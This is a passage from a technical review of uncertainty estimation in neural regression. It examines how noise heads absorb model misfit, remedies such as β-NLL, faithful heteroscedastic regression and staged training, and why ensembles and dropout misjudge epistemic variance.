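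Bishop and Qazaz (1996), in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, described this bias soon after Nix and Weigend's paper. When one estimates the mean and variance of a single quantity from N measurements by maximum likelihood, the estimated variance is on average (N − 1)/N times the true variance, or three quarters of it for four measurements. Regression models fit many more parameters, so the bias can be far larger. Where the fitted curve passes exactly through a label, the estimated noise variance goes to zero.

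Bishop and Qazaz tested maximum likelihood on 100 datasets of ten points each, drawn from a sinusoidal function whose noise variance grew with x². The model of the mean had five adjustable weights. Maximum likelihood systematically underestimated the noise. Its test log-likelihood averaged −17.1 per point, even after they left out the runs where a near-zero variance had produced extreme values. A Bayesian version, which averaged over candidate curves, scored −1.38.

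Both errors can occur in the same fit. For least squares, the expected squared residual at training input xᵢ is

σ²(1 − h(xᵢ)) + b(xᵢ)²,

where h is the leverage and b is the misfit. Take the straight line fitted to the slightly bent function from the previous section, with 11 labels and σ² = 0.01. Averaged over the inputs, the first part is 0.00818 and the second is 0.00195, which add up to 0.0101. A single noise estimate for the whole dataset would be almost exactly right on average, although the line has the wrong shape and has also absorbed nearly a fifth of the label noise. The error on fresh labels would average 0.0138. An estimate that could vary with the input would look heteroscedastic, with an expected value of 0.0083 at x = 2 and 0.0124 at x = 10, when in fact the noise is the same everywhere.

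Misfit can make the split wrong even when the total uncertainty is right. If every network in an ensemble predicts 1.1 where f(x) = 1.0, and each noise head has learned a variance of 0.02, the total-variance split gives 0.02 of noise and no epistemic uncertainty. The total matches the expected squared error, but half of it comes from the misfit, which a better fit would remove.

### Why single labels leave the noise undetermined

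A dataset of 1,000 labels, each at a different input, could come from a smooth function plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, or from a very wiggly function that passes through every label with no noise. Both explanations fit the data, and so does any other curve g if we treat the residual y − g(x) as noise.

A network can reach a lower loss by fitting every label than by learning the true smooth function. The true function with the true noise variance has an average loss of about −1.80. A curve through every label with predicted variance v = 0.0001 has a loss of −4.61, and reducing v further lowers the loss without limit.

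Yi and Bessa prove a version of this for a single label, when training can set μ and v freely. The slope in μ is zero only if μ = y. The squared residual is then zero and the slope in v is 1/(2v), which is positive for every finite v. The loss therefore has no finite stationary point where training could stop, so μ approaches the label and v shrinks towards zero. Yi and Bessa conclude that training the mean and the variance together is unstable, and use this to explain the poor estimates that they and others have observed.

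The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the proof supports. Two different labels at the same input do give a stationary point, which for labels of 0.9 and 1.1 is μ = 1.0 and v = 0.01. In a real network the inputs also share weights, so bending the curve towards one label changes the predictions for neighbouring inputs, and penalties on the weights limit the bending further. These restrictions may well create stationary points that unrestricted outputs lack. But the proof does show that when each input has a single label, any stationary point must come from the restrictions rather than the data.

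*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) studies very large networks, with one network for the mean and another for the standard deviation. It mainly varies the strength of the regularisation (penalties that favour simpler functions) on each network. The mean may overfit the labels, or it may stay flat while the other network explains all the residuals as random noise. The paper uses tools from statistical physics to describe phase transitions between these outcomes. The same labels can therefore yield very different noise estimates, depending on regularisation settings unrelated to how noisy the labels are.

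Assuming that f is smooth makes the problem solvable. If f changes little between neighbouring inputs, the difference between two neighbouring labels is almost entirely noise, and half the average squared difference estimates σ². For example, if 1,000 inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and f has a slope of at most 2.5, neighbouring values of f differ by at most 0.0025, which adds no more than about 0.000003 to an estimate of 0.01. If f can oscillate within a thousandth of a unit, this calculation cannot separate the noise from changes in f.

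Close neighbours are also rare when there are many input variables. Dividing each of ten variables into ten steps gives ten billion cells, so a dataset of ordinary size leaves nearly all of them empty. The noise estimate then depends heavily on how the network interpolates between distant points, and nobody chose that behaviour for estimating noise. Repeated labels at the same input avoid the problem.

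### Weak gradients where the predicted noise is large

Training can also fail to reach a good solution that the network can represent. The gradient of the loss with respect to μ is (μ − y)/v, so a large predicted variance v weakens the correction to the mean. In regions the network has not yet learned, the residuals are large, so the noise head learns a large v, and the mean then improves more slowly.

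Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that training with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood can give a poor fit even on an easy problem. Their labels followed y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network that minimised the squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, while one trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood still fitted part of the curve badly after ten million. They report the same problem with different optimisers, settings and architectures.

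Under the Gaussian likelihood loss, the slope with respect to the prediction is the size of the error divided by the predicted variance v. Suppose the prediction runs flat through the middle of a wave in one region and fits well in another. In the flat region the average squared error is about 0.08, and v settles near that value. The prediction misses a label at the crest by 0.4, which gives a slope of 0.4/0.08 = 5. In the well-fitted region a typical error is 0.01 and v is 0.0001, so the slope is 100. The error is 40 times smaller than at the crest, but the slope is 20 times larger. Under squared error the slope is proportional to the error, so it would be 40 times larger at the crest.

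In Seitzer and colleagues' experiment, the network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the residuals. This state was locally stable because the errors above and below the line balanced each other. Once the network began to fit part of the wave, the predicted variance there shrank and that part's influence on training grew. Seitzer and colleagues call this the "rich get richer" effect and express the imbalance as a change in how often training effectively samples each point. For points in the badly fitted region, the effective probability fell from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000. The effect concerns the path of training, and in principle the minimum of the loss still has the correct mean.

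Nix and Weigend warned of the same problem in 1994. They wrote that if errors are weighted by 1/v early in training, the network wrongly treats patterns with large initial errors as noisy, gives them little weight, and learns little more about them. To avoid this, they trained the mean first with ordinary squared error. Seitzer and colleagues instead changed the loss to reduce the influence of v.

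The weighting helps where v reflects real noise, because a noisy label carries less information about f. Nix and Weigend added noise of known, varying size to labels from a one-dimensional function. Training the mean and variance together, after the initial stages, reduced the squared error on fresh data from 0.593 to 0.570 of the labels' variance, while a model that knew the true function would have scored 0.563. Kendall and Gal also presented the weighting as an advantage, since it lets a network discount outliers. But the network learns v only from its own residuals, which look much the same whether the labels are noisy or the function is hard to learn. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) therefore distinguishes a bias against points with high true variance from a bias against points that the mean predicts poorly.

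In one of Seitzer and colleagues' tests, on predicting the motion of a sliding object, a network trained with the standard loss effectively ignored some of the data by predicting high uncertainty for it. They found that these data points were the most important ones to model correctly, because they captured the physical interactions. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) still lists optimisation among three problems with noise heads, alongside overfitting of the variance and problems with the network's internal representations.

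### A hard function with almost no noise

Jiménez and colleagues use the absorption of misfit for a broader argument, that the standard division of uncertainty is incomplete. Their main example is the oscillating function that the previous section mentioned. It has one input between 0 and 1, and the labels are

y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise variance σ²(x) = x⁴.

On the right, the function is simple and the noise is large, with a variance of 1 at x = 1. On the left, the function oscillates and the noise variance is only 0.0001 at x = 0.1. A correct method should therefore report high epistemic uncertainty and low noise on the left.

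Their ensemble, in which every member had a noise head, instead gave a low epistemic estimate, because its members all missed the oscillations in much the same way. The noise heads predicted substantial noise where there was almost none. A flat prediction through a sine wave of amplitude 1 has an average squared residual of 0.5, thousands of times the true noise variance at x = 0.1.

More data helped on the right, but the overestimate on the left persisted when the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples. The ensemble's average deviation from the true function on the test set fell from 0.147 with 100 examples to 0.100 with 500. Its epistemic variance fell from 0.007 to 0.004, or standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.06. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the labels lie roughly symmetrically around the learned mean on the left, making a systematic error look like random scatter. They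 also tried seven other methods, and every method with a low epistemic estimate overestimated the noise on the left.

This is a severe test. The function completes between six and seven oscillations to the left of x = 0.14, where only about 23 of the 500 training examples fall on average. No method could reconstruct the curve from so few points without being told its form. The ensemble's division of the uncertainty is still wrong, because a lack of data should produce a high epistemic estimate. But the example only shows what happens when the data are too sparse for the function, so we can't tell from it whether the problem would persist with abundant data.

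The second test used records of New York taxi trips, with the logarithm of the duration as the label. The true noise is unknown here, so an ensemble trained on all 1.2 million training trips served as the reference for an ensemble trained on 1% of them. The smaller ensemble's average noise variance was 0.1222, and its average difference from the reference was only 0.0004. The difference was larger in regions where the model had larger errors, as the argument predicts. But the reference also comes from noise heads, so any misfit that both ensembles share would cancel in the comparison. Measuring that misfit requires a problem where σ²(x) is known, such as the synthetic one.

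### What the noise output is still good for

If the noise head learns σ² plus the squared misfit, it is a poor measure of the noise, but it has learned the expected squared error of the mean prediction, which many users want. Someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction may not care why it could be wrong. Jiménez and colleagues note that selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is too uncertain, benefits more from total uncertainty than from epistemic uncertainty alone.

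*Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) makes use of the misfit that enters the noise estimate. It studies agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, where the model may be too small to represent everything. The paper hypothesises that the learned variance should also predict errors due to limited capacity, because the network can keep its loss small by raising the variance where it can't predict accurately.

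Nix and Weigend trained a network on 1,000 points from a synthetic problem with the function sin(3x) sin(5x) and tested it on 100,000 new ones. The predicted standard deviation had a correlation of 0.548 with the actual size of the error. The true standard deviation of the noise had a correlation of only 0.584, because knowing the spread exactly does not tell us how large a particular error will be. About 67.0% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% expected for a normal distribution.

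They then applied the method to measurements of a laser's intensity, where the known noise was rounding error of at most half a unit and about the same size everywhere. The network predicted each measurement from the previous 25, and its predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.50, the minimum they allowed, to 6.92. Rounding could not account for the larger values, so they interpreted the output as showing where the model was poor, which is an epistemic use of the noise head. The correlation between the predicted standard deviations and the actual errors was 0.557 in training but 0.366 on the evaluation data, where only 88.0% of the errors fell within two predicted standard deviations. The output therefore ranked errors to some extent but underestimated their size on new data, as expected if the network had fitted some features specific to its 1,000 original measurements.

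More recent evidence is less direct. Yi and Bessa compared many methods on eight public datasets, after rescaling each method's total variance so that its 95% intervals contained 95% of a separate validation set. Nearly all the methods, including ordinary networks with noise heads, then had intervals that contained close to 95% of the test labels. This shows that a single correction factor can often make the total variance usable, but it is weak evidence about the uncorrected variance or how the total divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

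The defence also depends on new inputs resembling the training inputs. The noise head learns the errors of the mean prediction where there are labels, but the loss does not constrain its output in regions without them. This is why Kendall and Gal warn that aleatoric estimates cannot identify unfamiliar inputs.

Even when the total is accurate, how much of it is noise matters for deciding what to do next. If the head outputs 0.02 when σ² = 0.01, someone setting the width of a prediction interval can use 0.02 as it stands. But someone deciding whether to collect more data or train a larger network would wrongly conclude that the remaining error is all noise and that neither would help. If they know σ², they can avoid this mistake by subtracting it from the head's output, as DEUP does with its predicted errors, provided that the head was trained on held-out residuals.

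## Can better training make the noise output accurate?

Training with the usual loss can stall before it reaches the minimum, and even at the minimum the predicted noise variance is wrong wherever the mean prediction is off. Most proposed remedies address the stalling. They often improve the mean prediction, which reduces the error included in the noise estimate, but few of them change the noise head's training target.

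### Reweighting the loss

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each label's loss by a power of the predicted noise variance v:

L = ⌊v^β⌋ · [(y − μ)²/(2v) + ½ log v], with β between 0 and 1.

The half-brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant, so it rescales the gradients and adds none of its own. The slopes become

slope in μ = (μ − y)/v^(1−β)

slope in v = (v − (y − μ)²)/(2v^(2−β)).

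This loss, called β-NLL, equals the original loss when β = 0 and gives the mean the same gradient as squared error when β = 1. Seitzer and colleagues suggest starting at 0.5. In the sine-wave example, the original loss gave a slope of 5 at the badly fitted crest and 100 in the well-fitted region. With β = 0.5 the slopes are 1.4 and 1, so training no longer neglects the crest.

Networks trained this way fitted the sine wave without difficulty. On the sliding-object task, the test error of the mean fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064, close to the 0.0068 from squared error. The gain was smaller on 12 public datasets. Squared error was among the most accurate losses on all 12, while β = 0.5 was among them on seven and the original loss on five.

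For any β, the slope in v is zero when v equals the average squared residual, so the noise estimate still includes the misfit. Seitzer and colleagues say that the right β depends on whether the badly predicted examples are noisy or merely difficult. They leave that judgement to the user, even though the noise head was meant to distinguish the two.

### Keeping the noise head away from the mean

The two heads usually share most of the network's layers, so even with β = 1 the noise head's gradient alters the features that the mean prediction relies on. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* removes this influence with two changes. The mean trains on plain squared error, and the noise head's gradient stops before it reaches the shared layers. The loss is

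(y − μ)²/2 + (y − ⌊μ⌋)²/(2v) + ½ log v,

where v depends on the shared features but cannot change them. The proof that this protects the mean is short. If the network and a copy without a noise head start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, every update to the shared layers and the mean head is identical, so the two make the same mean predictions.

In tests on 11 public datasets, the mean predictions matched those of the mean-only network. On one of them, with labels scaled to unit variance, both had an error of 0.025, against 0.533 for the original loss and 0.159 for β-NLL with β = 0.5. The guarantee also means that the method can never beat the mean-only network. Weighting labels by their noise sometimes helps, and β-NLL did slightly better than the mean-only network on some measurements of how well a gene-silencing tool works (0.272 against 0.279).

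The noise head still learns noise plus misfit. To remove the misfit, the paper proposes training one network on noisy labels and another on clean ones, then subtracting the clean network's variance output from the noisy network's to estimate the noise. The test used a network that compresses and reconstructs images of handwritten digits. On clean images, its variance output was high along the edges of the digits, where compression loses detail. The researchers then added noise in a rectangular patch, rotated by an angle that depended on the digit. The subtraction recovered the patches.

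For the straight line fitted to a bent function, the expected squared residual is σ²(1 − h) + b² with noisy labels and b² with clean ones, where h is the leverage and b the misfit. Subtracting the second from the first leaves σ²(1 − h), which averages 0.0082 over the 11 inputs when σ² is 0.01. This is less than σ² because the line absorbed some of the noise. The gene-silencing data had no clean labels, so the researchers used averages of repeated experiments instead. An average of three repeats keeps a third of the noise variance, so the subtraction recovers at most two thirds of it.

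With both a noisy and a clean label for the same input, a network can learn σ²(x) more directly. The difference between the labels is the noise, so the network can be trained to predict its square without using a mean prediction.

Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, object that protecting the mean can leave the noise head without the features it needs. They rotated images of digits by random angles and trained a network to predict the angle. The label noise had a standard deviation of 11c + 1 degrees, where c is the digit, so it ranged from 1 degree for a zero to 100 for a nine. The mean depends only on the rotation and the noise only on the digit, so training the shared layers on the mean alone does not push them to represent the digit. After training, a simple classifier reading the last layer identified the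 digit 51% of the time with the faithful method, about the same as for a network with no noise head (52%), compared with 72% with β = 0.5 and 77% with Immer and colleagues' own method. These percentages measure what the last layer represents and only indirectly how accurate the noise estimates were.

### Changing what the network outputs

Immer and colleagues have the network output two other numbers, from which the mean and variance follow:

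η₁ = μ/v and η₂ = −1/(2v).

The natural parameters of a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v are η₁ = μ/v and η₂ = −1/(2v). A mean of 1.0 with a variance of 0.01 gives η₁ = 100 and η₂ = −50. The negative log-likelihood is convex in these parameters, so it has no separate local minima where the outputs could settle. Its gradients with respect to η₁ and η₂ are μ − y and v + μ² − y², and neither is divided by v.

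But changing how the network represents the mean and variance does not change which values make the labels most probable. If the mean prediction cannot fit f, the noise estimate still includes the resulting error. If an input has only one label, the loss can still fall without limit.

Immer and colleagues therefore treat regularisation as equally important. In the digit experiment, the test likelihood of β-NLL and the faithful method depended strongly on the size of the weight penalty. Instead of trying many penalties, they choose one for each layer by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the weight settings the prior allows. A prior that allows very wiggly functions spreads its probability over many possible sets of labels and leaves little for the observed set, so maximising the marginal likelihood discourages memorising. They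 estimate the marginal likelihood with a Laplace approximation, which also provides an epistemic variance.

### Estimating the noise in each label

Zhang and colleagues changed what the noise estimate converges to. Their method, denoising variance attenuation, leaves the mean prediction alone and gives every training label its own estimated error, êᵢ·s(xᵢ). Here s is the estimated noise level and the êᵢ are adjustable numbers, one per label. The loss subtracts the estimated error from the label before comparing it with the prediction:

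(yᵢ − êᵢs(xᵢ) − μ(xᵢ))²/(2v) + ½ log v.

Left free, the êᵢ would simply explain away every residual. After each update, the method therefore rescales them so that they average zero and have variance one, as real noise divided by its standard deviation would in a large dataset. For noise of constant size, the best s² is the variance of the residuals, where the usual loss gives their mean square. With many labels its expected value is

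σ² + variance of the misfit across inputs.

The usual estimate also includes the square of the average misfit. So with σ² = 0.01, the new estimate would be correct if the mean prediction were 0.1 too high everywhere. If the prediction were instead 0.1 too high at half the inputs and 0.1 too low at the other half, the new estimate would be 0.02, the same as with the usual loss.

Least squares with an adjustable constant makes the training residuals average exactly zero, and so does a network trained to convergence on squared error if its output has an unpenalised constant. In that case the formula promises no improvement at all. The experiments nevertheless found one. Zhang and colleagues trained on 1,000 points from f(x) = x(1 + sin x) with added noise of known variance:

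| True noise variance | Usual loss | Denoising method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 1.87 |
| 2.0 | 4.02 | 2.54 |
| 8.0 | 10.35 | 9.03 |

The formula can explain the fall from 2.41 to 1.12 only if the predictions were off by about 1.1 on average in one direction, which is possible if the mean network had not converged. Otherwise, something else must have caused the improvement, such as stopping the optimisation before s² reached its final value.

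The usual loss overshoots by about 2 at every noise level, as expected if it adds a fixed misfit to σ². The pattern is even clearer in a test on indoor photographs, where noise was added to the depth labels and the prediction network was kept fixed. With added variances of 0.01, 0.25 and 1.0, the usual loss gave estimates of 0.105, 0.344 and 1.093, each 0.093 to 0.095 above the added variance. Some of that excess may be noise that the labels already contained. The denoising method gave 0.021, 0.281 and 1.056.

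When the noise varies with the input, the method divides the data into segments and rescales the êᵢ within each, but the results are less consistent. With one type of network and a noise setting of 1.0, the error in the estimated variance rose from 0.32 to 0.40. The method also cannot separate input noise from label noise. If y = x and both noises have variance 2, any two variance estimates that add up to 4 fit equally well.

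### Training the mean, the noise and the posterior in turn

Yi and Bessa train separate networks, one after another, so that the noise estimate and the mean never change at the same time. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train a network for the mean with squared error.
2. Freeze it, and train a variance network on its squared residuals.
3. Freeze the variance, and train a Bayesian neural network that starts from the mean network's weights. The average of its predictions is the new mean, and their variance is the epistemic uncertainty.
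4. Return to step 2 with the new mean. Keep the round with the highest marginal likelihood.

Step 2 relies on the distribution of the squared residual r = (y − μ)². Suppose that μ equals f. Then y − μ is the noise e, which is normal with mean zero and variance σ²(x), so r = σ²(x)Z², where Z = e/σ(x) is a standard normal variable. Gamma distributions are a family of distributions over positive numbers with a shape α, a rate λ and mean α/λ. Z² follows the Gamma distribution with α = λ = ½. Multiplying a Gamma variable by σ² divides its rate by σ² and leaves its shape unchanged, so r follows a Gamma distribution with shape ½, rate 1/(2σ²) and mean σ². If σ² = 0.01, the rate is 50.

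The variance network outputs α and λ at each input and minimises the Gamma negative log-likelihood,

log Γ(α) − α log λ − (α − 1) log r + λr,

where Γ is the gamma function, a smooth extension of the factorial. The noise estimate is α/λ.

If we fix α at ½ and write λ = 1/(2v), this loss becomes ½ log v + r/(2v) plus terms that do not depend on v, which is the Gaussian loss with a frozen mean. Any advantage has to come from letting α vary and from having the network output α and λ instead of v. The slope in λ is r − α/λ, so the best α/λ over many labels at one input is still the average squared residual.

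The derivation replaced μ with f, which Yi and Bessa justify by assuming that the squared misfit b² shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. With a finite dataset, r still averages σ² + b², and more data will shrink b only if the network can represent f and training finds it.

### Tests on data with known noise

Yi and Bessa built a dataset for testing the noise estimates, using physics simulations of a composite material. The network receives a sequence of 100 deformations and predicts the stresses. The noise comes from the random positions of the particles in the material, so Yi and Bessa could estimate its size by simulating the same deformation sequence with many particle arrangements. The number of arrangements per input is 100 in one appendix and 50 in another. If the noise is normal, the standard deviations used as ground truth are uncertain by about 7% with 100 arrangements and 10% with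 50.

They measured accuracy by the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions. For a single output this is √((f − μ)² + (σ − σ̂)²), where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise, so it combines the error in the mean with the error in the noise. One experiment kept the whole procedure and changed only the loss of the variance network:

| Loss for the variance network | Distance, 50 sequences | Distance, 1,000 sequences | Error of the mean, 50 sequences | Error of the mean, 1,000 sequences |
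|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-NLL (β = 0.5) | 0.0426 | 0.0104 | 24.67% | 5.76% |
| Natural parameters | 0.0361 | 0.0099 | 16.26% | 6.13% |
| Gamma | 0.0210 | 0.0067 | 15.05% | 4.82% |

The Gamma loss was best throughout. With 50 sequences, its mean was only slightly more accurate than that of the natural-parameter loss, but its distance was 42% smaller, so most of that difference probably comes from the noise estimate. The comparison with β-NLL is less clear because β-NLL's mean was much worse. All three losses have the same target when the mean is frozen, so the differences between them must come from how well the variance network trained.

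The benefit of separating the networks is harder to establish. The full procedure clearly beat ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a sampled Bayesian network whose mean and noise had trained together, all of which overestimated the noise. But its distance was similar to that of one ordinary network trained jointly with β-NLL, with the best of five β values. That network gives no epistemic estimate, and choosing β took 410 seconds, compared with 378 seconds for the full procedure with two passes through steps 2 and 3.

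The quality of the epistemic estimate depended on how step 3 approximated the posterior. The best results came from a sampling method that adds random noise to gradient descent, so that the weights keep moving among plausible values. When Yi and Bessa used an ensemble instead, the mean and the noise estimate improved over joint training, but the members converged to nearly the same function, so the epistemic variance was too small.

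A second dataset has about 38 age guesses for each face, so their spread serves as the true noise. The distance was 13.50 with the procedure and 18.56 with β-NLL, but the procedure's 95% intervals contained the true value for only 55% of the test images. The mean prediction had a root-mean-square error of 17.72, presumably in years, so the assumption of vanishing misfit is far from true here. The epistemic variance did not reflect how wrong the mean was.

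Yi and Bessa also tested images unlike the training data, such as images with 0 to 200 cells after training on images with 50 to 150. Only the epistemic part should rise in such a test. In the main text, they report that both the epistemic and aleatoric parts rose, and they attribute some of the increase to an inflated noise estimate. But in an appendix, they describe the noise estimate as stable outside the training range. The true noise in these images is unknown, so neither description can be checked.

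### Where the misfit goes

Separate training makes the noise estimate depend on how well the mean network fits in the first step, because the variance network learns only from the residuals that the mean network leaves. Yi and Bessa defend the procedure by arguing that the mean network is easier to train alone and so leaves less misfit. They observed this on all their datasets but did not prove it. If the mean network fitted a flat line through the oscillations of the function from the previous section, the variance network would learn them as noise.

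Repeating the steps may or may not fix this. The Bayesian network weights each label by one over the estimated noise variance. If the estimate is 0.08 where the true variance is 0.0001, 800 labels together get the weight that one should have, so they do little to correct the network's mean there. The low weight also widens the posterior, so the epistemic estimate at least rises in the right place. Yi and Bessa report that the results settled within two rounds. In one run, the first mean network had overfitted the noise, and further rounds corrected the overfitting.

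A separate problem is that the variance network learns from training residuals, which lack any noise the mean network has memorised. Yi and Bessa keep the variance network small and stop its training early, which prevents erratic estimates but cannot restore the missing noise. Held-out residuals would include all the noise, but also the error that label noise caused in the predicted mean.

### If the noise variance were supplied

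An experimenter who added the noise could skip the variance network and give σ² to the Bayesian network directly, so that every label has its correct weight from the start. On the oscillating function, where the noise variance is x⁴, labels at x = 0.1 would count 10,000 times as much as labels at x = 1, which pushes the network to fit the part it tends to miss. Fixing the variance also seems to make Bayesian training more reliable, even when the fixed value is only an estimate. With one approximate method on a dataset of concrete strengths, the error of the predicted mean was 73.6 when the noise variance was learned jointly with the mean and 5.6 when it was fixed.

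Correcting the noise estimate could make the total predictive variance less accurate. Suppose that the mean prediction is off by 0.1, σ² is 0.01 and the posterior variance is 0.001. A learned noise variance of 0.02 gives a total of 0.021, close to the expected squared error of 0.02. With the correct noise variance the total is 0.011, and prediction intervals based on it would be too narrow. The learned noise variance included the error in the mean, which the posterior variance does not capture if all the functions in the posterior miss f in the same way. That error has to be estimated separately, for example with a second model of the errors, as in DEUP.

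## What do ensembles and similar methods measure as epistemic uncertainty?

Even if every noise head were accurate, the total-variance split would still need its epistemic term, the variance of the mean predictions. What this term measures depends on how a method produces multiple predictions for the same input.

### What varies from one prediction to the next

Members of a deep ensemble start from different weights and train on the same examples, usually in a different order. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a different set of units on each pass.

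A Bayesian neural network predicts with weight settings drawn from its posterior, or in practice from an approximation to it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts the approximations into three groups. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior, and the survey includes Monte Carlo dropout in this group. Sampling methods move through the space of weights and visit probable settings more often. The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the trained weights. Jiménez and colleagues note that the Laplace and variational methods often cover only one of the many separate regions of weights that fit the data well.

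An epistemic neural network takes a random index z as a second input. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris explain in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) that training does not change the distribution of z. Training adjusts the weights so that predictions depend less on z as data accumulate, and the spread that remains across values of z is the epistemic estimate. An epinet is a small network of this kind attached to an ordinary one, so trying many values of z takes little compute. Ensembles fit the same scheme if z is the index of the ensemble member, and so do Bayesian networks if z selects the weights.

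Guilhoto and colleagues also point out that the variance of the predicted means misses some disagreement between networks. If two networks both predict a mean of 1.0 but predict noise variances of 0.01 and 0.03, the epistemic variance is zero even though their noise estimates differ. This gap does not matter when σ² is known.

Ensembles and dropout have no step that sets the spread of their predictions according to σ² or the number of labels. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves in general that duplicating every training example does not change the spread of dropout's predictions. The average loss stays the same for any weights, so the best weights and the spread stay the same too. A Bayesian posterior would become narrower, because the copies would count as new evidence.

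They call their result somewhat contrived, but dropout variance also fails to shrink with more labels in a small example. Take a network with a single unit, which outputs w when the unit is on and 0 when dropout switches it off, in 10% of passes. If we train it on n labels at one input, the best w is the average label. When that average is 1.0, the network predicts 1.0 in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 0.09 for any n. With a flat prior and σ² = 0.01, the correct epistemic variance is 0.001 for ten labels and 0.00001 for a thousand. Splitting the prediction across 100 such units reduces the dropout variance to about 0.0011, which happens to be roughly right for ten labels but is about a hundred times too large for a thousand. Some later methods tune the dropout rate to the data, which Osband and colleagues consider an improvement, but one without guarantees about how fast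 the spread shrinks.

### The training run and the dataset

Besides the misfit, Jiménez and colleagues give a second reason why epistemic estimates are incomplete. They apply the law of total variance to their division between the dataset and the training procedure:

variance of the prediction = average over datasets of the variance between training runs + variance over datasets of the average prediction.

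They call the first term procedural uncertainty and the second data uncertainty, which includes the effect of label noise. When the law is applied in this order, variance that arises only from the combination of dataset and starting weights counts as procedural. Adlam and Pennington described this ambiguity in how to assign the variance.

The members of a deep ensemble share one dataset, so their disagreement estimates only the procedural term, which comes from random choices in training. Averaging the members shrinks this term but leaves the data variance unchanged. If ten members disagree with a variance of 0.007, the random choices in training contribute only 0.0007 to the variance of their average.

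Measuring the data variance requires fresh datasets, which Jiménez and colleagues could draw for their oscillating function because they knew the function and the noise. They trained ten networks on each of 20 datasets and used the variance among all 200 networks as a reference, an idea they took from *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the average epistemic variance over the test inputs.

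| Method | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (sampling) | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

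The deep ensemble's estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 examples and a third with 500. Dropout's estimate hardly changed when the dataset grew fivefold, consistent with the one-unit example. With 100 examples, three methods exceeded the reference, two of them by a factor of 50 or more, although Jiménez and colleagues write that all the methods fall systematically below it. They attribute the high values to a failure to learn the function, and the noise estimates support this explanation. The sampled network's average noise standard deviation was 9.08, while the true value never exceeds 1.

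Surprisingly, the bootstrap ensemble gave slightly less variance than the plain ensemble. It trains each network on a dataset drawn with replacement from the original, so the data vary between members, and in large samples this variation approximates the data variance. Jiménez and colleagues point out that resampling can only reuse existing examples. If the original dataset has no examples from a whole oscillation, neither does any resampled dataset.

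For the taxi records, where nobody can draw fresh data, they split the training set into 100 separate parts of 12,067 trips and trained five networks on each. This captures real variation between datasets, but only for networks trained on 12,067 trips. Measuring the data variance of a network trained on all 1.2 million trips would require many times more data than exists.

### Networks that agree on a compromise

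Ensemble members can also stop disagreeing because they train well. Young proved this with an example in which the label at one location matches a hidden coin flip 90% of the time. All the training data come from another location, where the labels are random and carry no information about the coin. Knowing the coin would reduce uncertainty about the label at the first location by 0.368 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This reduction is the epistemic uncertainty under the mutual-information measure of Depeweg and colleagues.

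Young considers networks that train on many problems of this form, each with its own coin, and learn to turn a dataset into a prediction. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The network can represent the best possible prediction given the data, and no other prediction has as low an expected loss.
- With enough training, the network reaches that prediction from almost any random start.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and is zero when all the networks agree.

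Without the coin, the best prediction at the first location is 50:50. Every network converges to it, so their disagreement goes to zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368. In an ensemble of posterior samples, half of the members would predict 90% and the other half 10%, and their disagreement would give the correct value.

In the experiment, ensembles of eight small networks had an average disagreement of 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training. The first value came from the random starting weights and the second from convergence, so neither is related to 0.368.

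The same thing can happen in regression. Suppose that f(x) at some input is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, that the data cannot reveal which, and that the noise variance σ² is 0.01. Networks trained with squared error on many such simulated problems will all predict 1.0, so their disagreement is zero, although the correct epistemic variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The labels have variance 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 around 1.0, so a noise head would learn 0.05, and all of it would be classified as noise.

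This result applies most directly to networks trained across many problems. An ordinary ensemble, trained once on one dataset, has no labels at the location in question, so nothing in its training makes the members agree there. Guilhoto and colleagues proved that the epistemic term goes to zero as the amount of data grows if the model can represent the truth and its parameters converge to the correct values. In Young's example the second condition fails, because the training data contain no information about which way the coin fell.

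### Disagreement left over from the starting weights

Young's other theorem covers networks that fit one dataset exactly. It assumes a linear model with more weights than training examples, noiseless labels, and gradient descent on squared error with very small steps. The starting weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation α. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions spanned by the training inputs, so they keep their starting values in every other direction.

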